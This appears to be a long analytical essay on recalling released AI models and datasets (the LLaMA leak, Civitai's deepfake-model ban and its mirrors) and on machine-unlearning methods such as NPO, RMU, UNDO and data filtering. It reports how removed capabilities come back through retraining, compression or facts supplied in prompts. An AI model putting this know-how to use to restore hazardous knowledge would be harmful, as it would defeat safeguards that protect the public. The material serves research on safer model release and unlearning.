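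From 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, only to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and it spread quickly, CyberScoop reported. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

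GitHub's public record still includes one of those requests. On 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about llama-dl, a repository for downloading the weights, and stated that most copies of the repository infringed Meta's rights to the same extent. GitHub removed the whole network of 403 repositories, but the removal came 17 days after the leak and didn't affect the copies of the weights on BitTorrent.

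Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster but still failed to recall it. Its researchers published the model on 15 April 2024 and took it down within about a day, saying they had forgotten a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. Users who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them to Hugging Face again. Microsoft kept control of a version with 70 billion weights, which the team had announced but not yet uploaded.

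The original licence strongly affects what deletion can achieve. Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial research only, and people who got it from the leak had no licence, so a company that built a product on it risked a lawsuit. The academic team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, and left users to obtain the original themselves. Meta removed much of the incentive to use the leaked model in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 for commercial use.

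Microsoft released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so anyone who had downloaded the model could lawfully keep using and sharing it after Microsoft withdrew it. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also irrevocable for users who obey its terms. It lets the licensor restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the weights contain no mechanism for doing so.

A business may also misjudge the risk because of what it reads on a descendant's page. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent-child pairs and found differences in about 15% of them. The changes tended to be towards looser licences, sometimes in breach of the original terms. The parent's description was also about twice as long as the child's on average. If a publisher adds a warning to the original, users of its descendants may never see it.

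### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a site for sharing image-generation models, including many adapters that reproduce a particular person's appearance. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found 33,804 flagged as depicting real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 such models, nearly all of them on Civitai.

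In May 2025, Civitai banned AI models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that this would make non-consensual sexual images significantly harder to produce, at least for a time. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but it had announced the ban in advance, and users saved files before it took effect. Some shared a program that copied the files to Hugging Face in batches. In July, 404 Media reported the result in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

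Two later studies measured how many deleted models were still available. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) collected 23,947 image models that broke the rules of major sharing sites and found that 41% were mirrors of models from other sites. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) followed a 4chan board where people request and exchange fake nude images, and checked the models its users shared.

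| Models counted | Total | Deleted at the source but still available |
|---|---|---|
| Models of real people deleted by Civitai (404 Media) | at least 50,000 | over 5,000, about 10% |
| Rule-breaking models on an archive site (Wang and colleagues) | 8,318 | 997, or 12% |
| Explicit models shared on 4chan through an archive (Cui and colleagues) | about 1,430 | 63% |

Only 404 Media's figure is based on a list of deleted models, so only that figure indicates how many survived. It is a minimum because it excludes copies on other sites and on people's own computers. The 63% figure is high partly because people have the most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone, but it does suggest that the models people wanted most were the most likely to survive.

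None of these figures shows whether people made fewer fake images after the ban. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on the 4chan board in 41 days in early 2026, so the practice continued, but they have no comparable count from before May 2025. Some users also no longer needed the banned models. Training an adapter for a particular person once took around 20 photographs, but newer tools can work from one. About 56% of the items depicted people who weren't celebrities, and most of the banned models would have been useless for making those.

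Deletion did make the models harder to find. The copies on Hugging Face had names like "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would miss them. To find one, a user had to know about a separate website that matched the old names to the new addresses. That would put off a casual visitor to Civitai, but probably not a regular on the 4chan board.

Hugging Face could make the search even harder. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts. A site can also recognise exact copies of a file by their hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and Civitai used hashes to identify its models. But a slight change to a file would change its hash, and four-fifths of the repositories had no description that might alert users or moderators. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports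 that Hugging Face removed only some of the models whose addresses Transformer had sent it.

A deleted model also stops receiving improvements from its maker. This matters little for an adapter that already does what its user wants, but more for a general language model, whose advantage shrinks as free models improve.

### Datasets that researchers kept using

Withdrawn datasets survive in much the same ways. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC contained surveillance video of people on Duke University's campus. Their owners withdrew both in 2019 after critics objected that the people shown had never consented.

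In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. According to the summary of their findings in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the two withdrawn datasets remained widely available on file-sharing sites and in derivatives. Researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawal.

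A derivative might be a cleaned-up selection of the photographs, or the same video with new labels. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* points out that such versions lose the warnings and documentation of the original, so a researcher could use withdrawn photographs without knowing they had been withdrawn. The count of papers shows that withdrawal fell far short of ending the datasets' use, but it leaves out unpublished work at companies and doesn't show how much more the datasets would have been used if their owners had left them online.

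Withdrawal can also hinder scrutiny. MIT researchers withdrew Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, after an audit found offensive labels. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems and makes further research harder. The objection has some force, since an auditor is more likely than a determined user to respect a withdrawal. But it gives little weight to the people in the photographs, who may reasonably want fewer copies in circulation even if some remain.

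### Deleting the data behind a trained model

Deleting training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The examples were needed to adjust the weights, and the finished model runs without them.

The law can treat a dataset separately from the models trained on it. In a 2025 settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the downloaded files. The settlement did not require it to delete or retrain any model. Destroying the files prevents Anthropic from using them again, but any model already trained on them would keep all its abilities.

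The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further in several cases. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete photographs from deactivated accounts and the face-recognition models it had developed with customers' photographs. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

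Such orders take away the model as well as the data it was trained on, so the company loses the capability until it can build a replacement. How long that takes depends on whether it can get similar data lawfully. The developer of a large language model would lose far more under such an order, because a small amount of unlawful data could force it to delete a model trained mostly on lawful material. It would lose less by removing only what the model learned from the unlawful data, if unlearning worked reliably.

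### Whom a recall order can reach

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on these models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, so a provider won't face different demands from 27 national authorities.

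Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, so it doesn't have to rely on the provider's account of the risks. If the experts' evaluation raises serious concern about a risk across the EU, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce that risk, which need not involve taking the model off the market.

These powers work well against a hosted model, because the provider can shut it off. If the provider has published the weights, it can delete its own page and ask other sites to remove their copies. A recall is meant to reach copies that people already have, but a provider can't disable a file on someone else's computer.

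Most people who build on a published model are outside Article 93 because they aren't providers of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could ask IBM to recall Granite 3.1, for example, but probably couldn't use the same article against the makers of the 146 models derived from it.

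An FTC order applies to the company it names. The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required it to delete its face-recognition models and also to tell third parties that had received its images or models to delete them. That can work when a company knows whom it supplied, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually has no list of who downloaded it. Because the FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, it would also have no obvious grounds for recalling a dangerous model that was lawfully made.

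Copyright notices reach more downstream copies because they go to the sites that host them, as Meta's did. Their legal basis is less secure, because courts have not settled whether weights, which a computer calculates, qualify for copyright. A decision by payment companies, which could cut off Civitai's income without a court order, did the most to clear models of real people off the site.

### Publishing what nobody can take back

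In a 2023 letter about LLaMA, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal accepted that open access lets outsiders find and fix weaknesses, supports research that a closed service would make difficult, and keeps a few large companies from controlling the technology (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). But they objected that a published model will always be available to people who want to misuse it, whereas a closed model's owner can update it or restrict its use after discovering abuse.

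Permanence is also one of the main attractions of open weights. Researchers who had used an open model instead of Codex could still repeat their experiments today, and a government order like the one in June 2026 could not have switched off a model running on a customer's own machines. However, publishers can't limit this permanence to honest users.

Supporters of open release can reply that publishing one more model adds little danger if a similar one is already freely available. This is a good argument for models well behind the leaders, but a weaker one for a model that would be the first of its kind to be freely available. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, so even the first developer to publish might be giving attackers access only a few months sooner. But if every developer reasons this way, dangerous capabilities will keep becoming permanently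 available, even though each release speeds this up by only a few months.

A developer can reduce the risk by offering the model through an API first and publishing the weights later if no serious problem appears. The delay is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the benefit users lose by waiting. Running the missing toxicity test would have delayed WizardLM-2's release only briefly. A trial period may be less informative about other dangers, because API customers can't strip out the model's safety training or fine-tune its weights freely, which anyone can do once the weights are public.

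## Removing a capability from a model's weights

A developer that discovers a dangerous skill during an API trial can try to remove it before publishing the weights. A company that has to stop using certain data may want to remove what its model learned from that data and keep the rest of the model.

Suppose a new law forbids the insurer to use genetic test results, which appear in some of the old claims used to train its small model. The insurer can quickly delete those claims from its records, but it can't simply delete what the model learned from them, because that isn't stored in a separate part of the weights file. Each claim slightly changed many weights during training, and the same weights also help the model sort claims for broken legs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge in language models as distributed and entangled in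 this way, which makes it hard to remove one piece without damaging others.

Training the model again from the start, without the unwanted material, would avoid the problem, but for a large model this usually costs too much. Unlearning methods train the existing model a little further instead. They need a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Training then lowers

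L = L(forget) + λL(retain)

where λ sets how much the retained abilities count. The methods differ mostly in how they define the loss on the forget set.

### Lowering the probability of unwanted answers

The obvious way to unlearn is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set to make its text less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever, and it pushes an answer's probability down just as hard after the model has stopped giving that answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model's general abilities soon collapse and it writes gibberish.

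Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model with a reference, which is normally the same model before unlearning. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted answer y after the prompt x, and p₀ the probability that the reference gives it. With r = p(y | x) ÷ p₀(y | x), the loss is

L(NPO) = (2 ÷ β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

taken over the forget set. Training lowers this loss by making r smaller. Differentiating it with respect to log p gives the strength of the push on each answer:

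push = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

Gradient ascent always has a push of 1. NPO's push also starts at 1, when r is 1, but fades as the answer becomes less likely. Suppose the insurer's original model gave "refer" a probability of 0.4 for a claim that mentions a genetic test. Once training has cut this to 0.04, r is 0.1 and, with β at 1, the push is 0.18. At a probability of 0.004, the push is only 0.02, so further training mostly affects other answers. A smaller β makes the push fade more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

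Negative preference optimization (NPO) takes its formula from a method for training models on human preferences. That method uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and NPO keeps only the rejected answer. Zhang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to make a model forget even 10% of the training data without ruining it, while NPO gave reasonable results at 50%.

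### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on the inside of the model rather than on its answers. As a model reads text, each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU picks a layer and trains the model so that unwanted text produces activations close to a random direction, while other text produces the same activations as before. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write the full loss as

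L(RMU) = average over forget set of ‖h(x) − cu‖² + α × average over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the activations on text x, h₀(x) is those of the original model, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The direction u is random but fixed, c sets its length, and α has the same role as λ. When the model processes text about viruses, its later layers receive something close to noise and can do little with it.

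The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, to which RMU's developers had applied their method. Its biology score fell from 64.3% to 30.4% and its cybersecurity score from 44.7% to 27.1%. It lost less than one point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Judged by these scores alone, RMU had removed nearly all of the unwanted knowledge and little else.

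### Testing for hidden knowledge

Low scores alone don't distinguish removal from suppression. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, then a world in which the right answer was 1949 would have produced the same weights, apart from random variation. In the notation of information theory,

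I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, Y is the right answer, and I measures how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger devised an experiment that can show when it is false. Retraining a model on the facts it is supposed to have lost would prove little, because the model might simply learn them again. They therefore use facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on T alone and test it on V. Retraining can't have taught the model the facts in V, so if it answers those questions correctly, the knowledge was in the weights all along. The result is

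recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy on V of the original model

with both models retrained on T before the test.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They set each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when they used RMU so aggressively in one series of tests that the model's accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

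The 88% somewhat overstates the recovery because the formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a model that guessed at random among four options would score 25%, which the formula counts as a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Measured from the 25% baseline, the model would still have recovered about 79% of what the developers had tried to remove.

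Some unlearning methods worked better on facts that the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays of invented people, then tried three methods of unlearning them. Two had recovery rates below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model that had never seen the birthdays could reach by guessing and retraining, so they had removed almost everything. The third, RMU, still had a high recovery rate. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning just before the model has to forget them, so good results on it may be weak evidence that a method can remove knowledge from the original training, which is what most developers want to remove.

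The experiment can prove that knowledge is still present but not that it is gone, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that uncovering T would not uncover V. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case with a model that hid some people's birthdays while still giving others. Unlearning had cut its accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The experiment also needs independent facts, so it can't be used to test for skills. Retraining a model on half of programming will improve the other half whether or not the weights still contained it.

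### Different weaknesses in NPO and RMU

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also asked the models to answer in their own words and had another model judge whether each reply contained the right answer. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time, compared with 16% after unlearning with RMU and 2% with NPO. NPO's lower share doesn't show that it removed the knowledge more thoroughly, because a model that can't write coherent sentences will also fail to give right answers. When asked about the risks of synthesising viral genomes, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment of text over and over.

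They repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The upper part of the table gives scores on the unwanted biology, where lower is better, and the last three rows give scores on abilities the model was supposed to keep.

| Test of Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted biology, after unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| After compressing the weights | 36% | 29% |
| After fine-tuning on school maths | 60% | 32% |
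| After fine-tuning on comparing sentences | 70% | 35% |
| After fine-tuning on judging the tone of reviews | 53% | 36% |
| After retraining on the removed topic | 69% | 79% |
| General knowledge (multiple choice) | 72% | 76% |
| School maths (written answers) | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 14% | 45% |

NPO held up slightly better than RMU against deliberate attempts to restore the biology knowledge, but RMU held up far better when the new training was unrelated to biology. A developer might therefore choose NPO if worried about deliberate misuse and RMU if worried about accidental restoration. Accidental restoration matters because most people who fine-tune a published model do so for ordinary purposes. A company that trained the NPO model on school maths would have unintentionally restored much of the biology knowledge, and would probably never have tested for it.

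NPO resisted deliberate retraining slightly better, but it left the model unable to solve a single maths problem. A test using only multiple-choice questions would not have revealed this damage, since both models did well on general knowledge in that format.

Compression can also undo unlearning. It made almost no difference to either method in the tests on WMDP, but it did on MUSE Books, a benchmark in which the model first learns books by fine-tuning and then has to forget them. NPO had cut the model's score on the forgotten books to 2.1, but compression to 4 bits per weight raised it to 30.3, probably because unlearning had moved many weights only a short distance and rounding moved them back. With RMU, compression lowered the score on the forgotten books from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered the score on the books the model was meant to keep from 59.6 to 25.8, so the first drop is not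 evidence of better unlearning. Since people routinely compress published models, a developer ought to test the compressed version as well as the one it releases.

### Who holds the weights

McKinney and colleagues measured how little retraining it takes to bring the biology back. Besides RMU, they tested ELM, which trains a model to respond as a novice would, and a method of their own, K-FADE. Most methods check the side effects of each step on a small sample of the retain set. K-FADE first estimates how strongly the model's outputs on the retain set depend on each combination of weights, then makes its changes where they depend least:

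θ ← θ + ηG⁻¹g

Here g is the direction that most quickly makes the model worse on the forget set, G is the estimate of how sensitive the retained outputs are, and η is the step size. All three methods lowered Zephyr's biology score to about 30%. K-FADE changed the model's answers to unrelated instructions about 40% less than RMU did.

None of this protected the models against further training. After 200 steps with eight examples each, nearly all of the biology performance had returned. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia text better, but did not withstand training on harmless papers about viruses and biology.

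They also found a cheap remedy for anyone who still controls the weights. The developer keeps a record of how unlearning changed each weight and adds the same change to the fine-tuned model:

new weights = θ(fine-tuned) + [θ(unlearned) − θ(original)]

The transfer takes one subtraction and one addition per weight and no training. It lowered the biology score again even in models that the researchers had trained directly on the forget set, but it restored only part of the original effect. K-FADE's changes survived the transfer better than RMU's or ELM's.

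A provider that sells fine-tuning through an API could apply this correction to every customised model before the customer uses it. The customer never handles the weights, so they can't undo the correction. A publisher of open weights can't do this, because the fine-tuning happens on other people's machines. It could publish the correction and ask users to apply it, but the people it most wants to stop would ignore the request. If the publisher had released the original weights earlier, those people could use the older file, which still has the skill, without any retraining.

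Shankar and colleagues argue that how deeply a capability should be removed depends on the attacker's access. They distinguish suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which would leave the model equivalent to one trained without the material. Suppression may be enough to stop a hosted model from reciting a copyrighted book to ordinary customers. For hazardous knowledge, they consider true forgetting the minimum, because a determined attacker may have the weights. That standard seems right for open-weight models but too strict for hosted ones, where suppression combined with monitoring can make misuse slower and easier to notice. Suppression alone is a weak barrier even in hosted models, since carefully written prompts can sometimes draw out the hidden knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that methods that resisted such prompts also tended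 to resist retraining on the removed topic.

### Methods that aim to resist retraining

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why removed knowledge comes back so fast. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along the few main directions, which many kinds of text share. Retraining on related text pushes along the same directions and often reverses more than 90% of the change. From a simplified model of training, they derive an approximate formula for how much of the change along one direction retraining reverses:

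recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves out the main directions when calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes the main directions from each weight update. They applied both techniques to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. The table gives scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 57.6% before unlearning. The retraining followed Deeb and Roger's design, and the retained share is measured relative to a 25% baseline, the score expected from guessing.

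| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 0.91 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 0.89 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 0.78 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 0.56 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 0.94 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 0.83 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 0.37 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 0.20 |

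The last row is a large improvement on the recovery rates of 2024, and the model's general knowledge score fell by less than half a point. Most of the gain came from CIR, since MCU did little by itself. The combination did less for RMU than for MLP Breaking. On the biology questions, adding CIR to RMU lowered the score after retraining only from 49.8% to 47.6%. The share of 0.20 was measured after one kind of retraining of limited length, and under Xiao and colleagues' formula, longer retraining should recover more. They argue that even unlimited retraining would not reliably restore the minor directions, because the updates along them cancel out, but this argument rests on the same simplified model of training.

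Other recent methods have been tested less stringently. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to tell from a model's activations whether it is writing toxic or harmless text, while training the model to make the classifier fail. If no difference remains in the activations, the later computation has nothing from which to produce toxic text. On GPT-2 Small, the average toxicity score fell to 0.096, versus 0.139 for NPO and 0.153 for RMU, and the researchers report that the method also withstands retraining. But they retrained on either ten toxic examples or a thousand harmless ones, and used models of at most about 2 billion weights. Toxic language is also more a way of writing than a body of knowledge, so it's unclear whether the method would work on virology.

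Choi and colleagues keep the loss the same but change how training updates the weights. Their method updates each matrix of weights as a whole, whereas standard training adjusts each weight separately. They report that less of the forgotten material returns after retraining. They also use a combined score for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness. When a 3-billion-weight Llama model had to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, one version of their method raised NPO's score from 0.61 to 0.72. When the model had to forget 10%, the score rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. A model retrained without the authors scored 0.74. These results are good, but the facts in TOFU are recent additions to the model and are probably easier to remove for good.

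Shankar and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to the middle of 2026, conclude that none of the families of methods they review achieves true forgetting. The better results since then suggest that developers can make a removed capability harder to recover, perhaps much harder, but cannot tell how hard recovery would be for an attacker who tries a new method.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

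In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to behave as if it lacked a capability would remove that capability from its weights. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two were practically indistinguishable. No unlearning method that works on outputs could do better. Yet when they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle, because much of its Korean ability had remained in its weights.

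They also trained a model with random starting weights on the oracle's outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The difference comes from the student's starting weights. Distillation, which a customer can use to copy a hosted model, passes on only what the teacher's outputs reveal. If a teacher that has unlearned Korean never outputs any, a student with random starting weights cannot learn it from that teacher, even though the teacher's weights still contain it.

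A developer can make a model unlearn a skill with an ordinary method such as NPO or RMU and then distil the result into a new model. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, this made relearning much slower, and in some cases about as slow as in a model that had never seen the material. The new model's resistance to relearning still depended on how well the first step worked. When the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division, RMU left the original model with 6.8% accuracy on those problems and cut its accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%. A cleaner method left 1.3% and 80% respectively, and the new model distilled from that result was more resistant.

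Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so they looked for something in between. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1, with β also at 1, the student starts from scratch. The developer then trains the damaged model on the outputs of the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95% of the performance worth keeping, or has gone through the training data once. More damage made the model harder to retrain but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

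Those figures come from models with about 100 million weights and from skills as distinct as Korean and long division. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-weight model Gemma 2, UNDO again made relearning slower, but the model scored 4.88% lower on general knowledge. Other methods made a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training used. A developer with the full training data and a large budget could test this, but a company that had only downloaded Gemma probably couldn't.

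A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one can, at little extra cost, unlearn the dangerous skill in the large model first and publish only the small one. The large model's weights still contain the skill after unlearning, so this method offers no protection if those weights leak.

### Leaving the material out of training

If a model's training data contains nothing about a subject, the model has no hidden knowledge of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove biology with possible military uses. A language model first compiled a list of terms that indicate such content from about 24,000 papers and other documents. A simple program then flagged training documents that contained at least two of these terms and passed the rest, about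 92%, without further checks. The cautious version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a more selective version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored about half of them.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took a day and a half on 80 specialised processors and used less than 1% of the computing that training did. Two months earlier, Lee and colleagues had argued that filtering on this scale was impractical. These figures considerably weaken that objection, at least for developers willing to lose some harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

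The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as the best unlearning methods in the comparison. McKinney and colleagues needed 200 steps to undo the removal they tested. The two tests used different models and data, but the difference is large enough to be meaningful. An attacker who trains a filtered model on 300 million tokens about dangerous biology is mostly teaching it the subject for the first time. No method of removal can make recovery harder than that, because anyone with the text and the hardware can teach a model something it has never seen.

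For a developer with a finished model, filtering takes more compute than any other option. Filtering the data takes little, but the developer must then repeat the entire training run. Distilling the existing model with UNDO would take 20 to 40% less compute than retraining. Filtering is therefore better suited to dangers the developer foresees before training, and distillation to those it discovers afterwards.

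The filter also takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model. Someone developing vaccines has good reasons to ask about virus mutations, and the general tests that O'Brien and colleagues used would not detect this loss. A developer could publish the filtered model and give approved researchers access to an unfiltered one through an API, but it would then have to protect the unfiltered weights.

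It is less clear how well filtering would work for skills made up mostly of ordinary ones, such as breaking into a computer system. A model needs particular facts to answer questions about a virus, and a developer can look for documents that contain them. But Kaunismaa and colleagues' models improved at harmful tasks after training only on harmless answers, so a filter or an unlearned teacher could let through much of what a broader skill requires.

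### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

Filtering removed biology facts from O'Brien and colleagues' models, but the models could still use those facts to answer questions when the researchers put them in the prompt. They could also use them if a search tool fetched them. The insurer would have the same problem with its genetic tests. Even if retraining removed every trace of the old results, the model could still use a new one that an adjuster pasted into a claim.

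A distilled model probably has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by fine-tuning, which tests how hard it is to put the knowledge back into the weights. But their method deliberately preserves the model's general abilities, including the ability to draw conclusions from a document in its prompt. Slow relearning therefore doesn't stop a user who can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

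How much this matters depends on what the user was missing. Someone who already has the right papers and understands them gains little from a model that can repeat them, but may still gain a great deal from one that can combine ten papers, adapt their methods and find the mistakes in a plan. Filtering leaves most of that ability in place. As models get better at working with unfamiliar material, keeping particular facts out of them is likely to provide less protection.

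Methods that disrupt activations work better here, because they interfere whenever the topic comes up, whether the information is in the weights or in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its activations on harmful text do not resemble the original ones. It complemented filtering well, because the filtered model lacked the facts and circuit breaking made it harder for the model to use them when someone supplied them.

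A provider that hosts such a model can also screen prompts and search results for the dangerous material. Once the weights are public, a user can fine-tune the model to weaken the disruption and then give it the documents. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or together, withstood that combination.

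## Deleting a retrieval store

Facts that a model looks up are much easier to remove than facts stored in its weights. Suppose the insurer licenses a collection of medical guides, and its software searches them whenever an adjuster asks a question. If the publisher withdraws the guide to knee surgery, the insurer can delete it from the collection within minutes without changing the model.

### From a question to an answer

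When the insurer first loads the guides, its software splits them into passages of a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector (its embedding), and the software stores these vectors in an index.

Later, an adjuster asks how long a roofer needs off work after a knee replacement. The embedding model turns the question into a vector q, and the software compares it with the vector d of each passage:

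similarity = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software copies the five best-matching passages into the model's prompt before the model answers.

Deletion can be exact because the guide affects the answer only through that copying step. Once its passages and their index entries are deleted, no question can retrieve them, however it is worded. Unlearning can't provide this certainty because nobody can list what a set of weights contains. The insurer still has to find every passage of the guide, including duplicates and older editions filed under another name.

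### Models built around a removable store

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model's weights only on public-domain text and permissively licensed material, mostly software. They put copyrighted and private text in a separate store, which the model searches as it writes, so that the developer can delete an owner's text if the owner objects.

The more successful version of SILO looks up single tokens instead of pasting passages into the prompt. Each entry in the store pairs one token with a vector for the words that came before it. The model finds the entries whose preceding words most resemble the current text, and their tokens raise the probability of the same tokens coming next. The probability of token y after text x is

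P(y | x) = λP(model) + (1 − λ)P(store)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the weights count. A deleted entry contributes nothing to P(store).

Min and colleagues compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

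| Test | SILO without store | SILO with store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on eight kinds of text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
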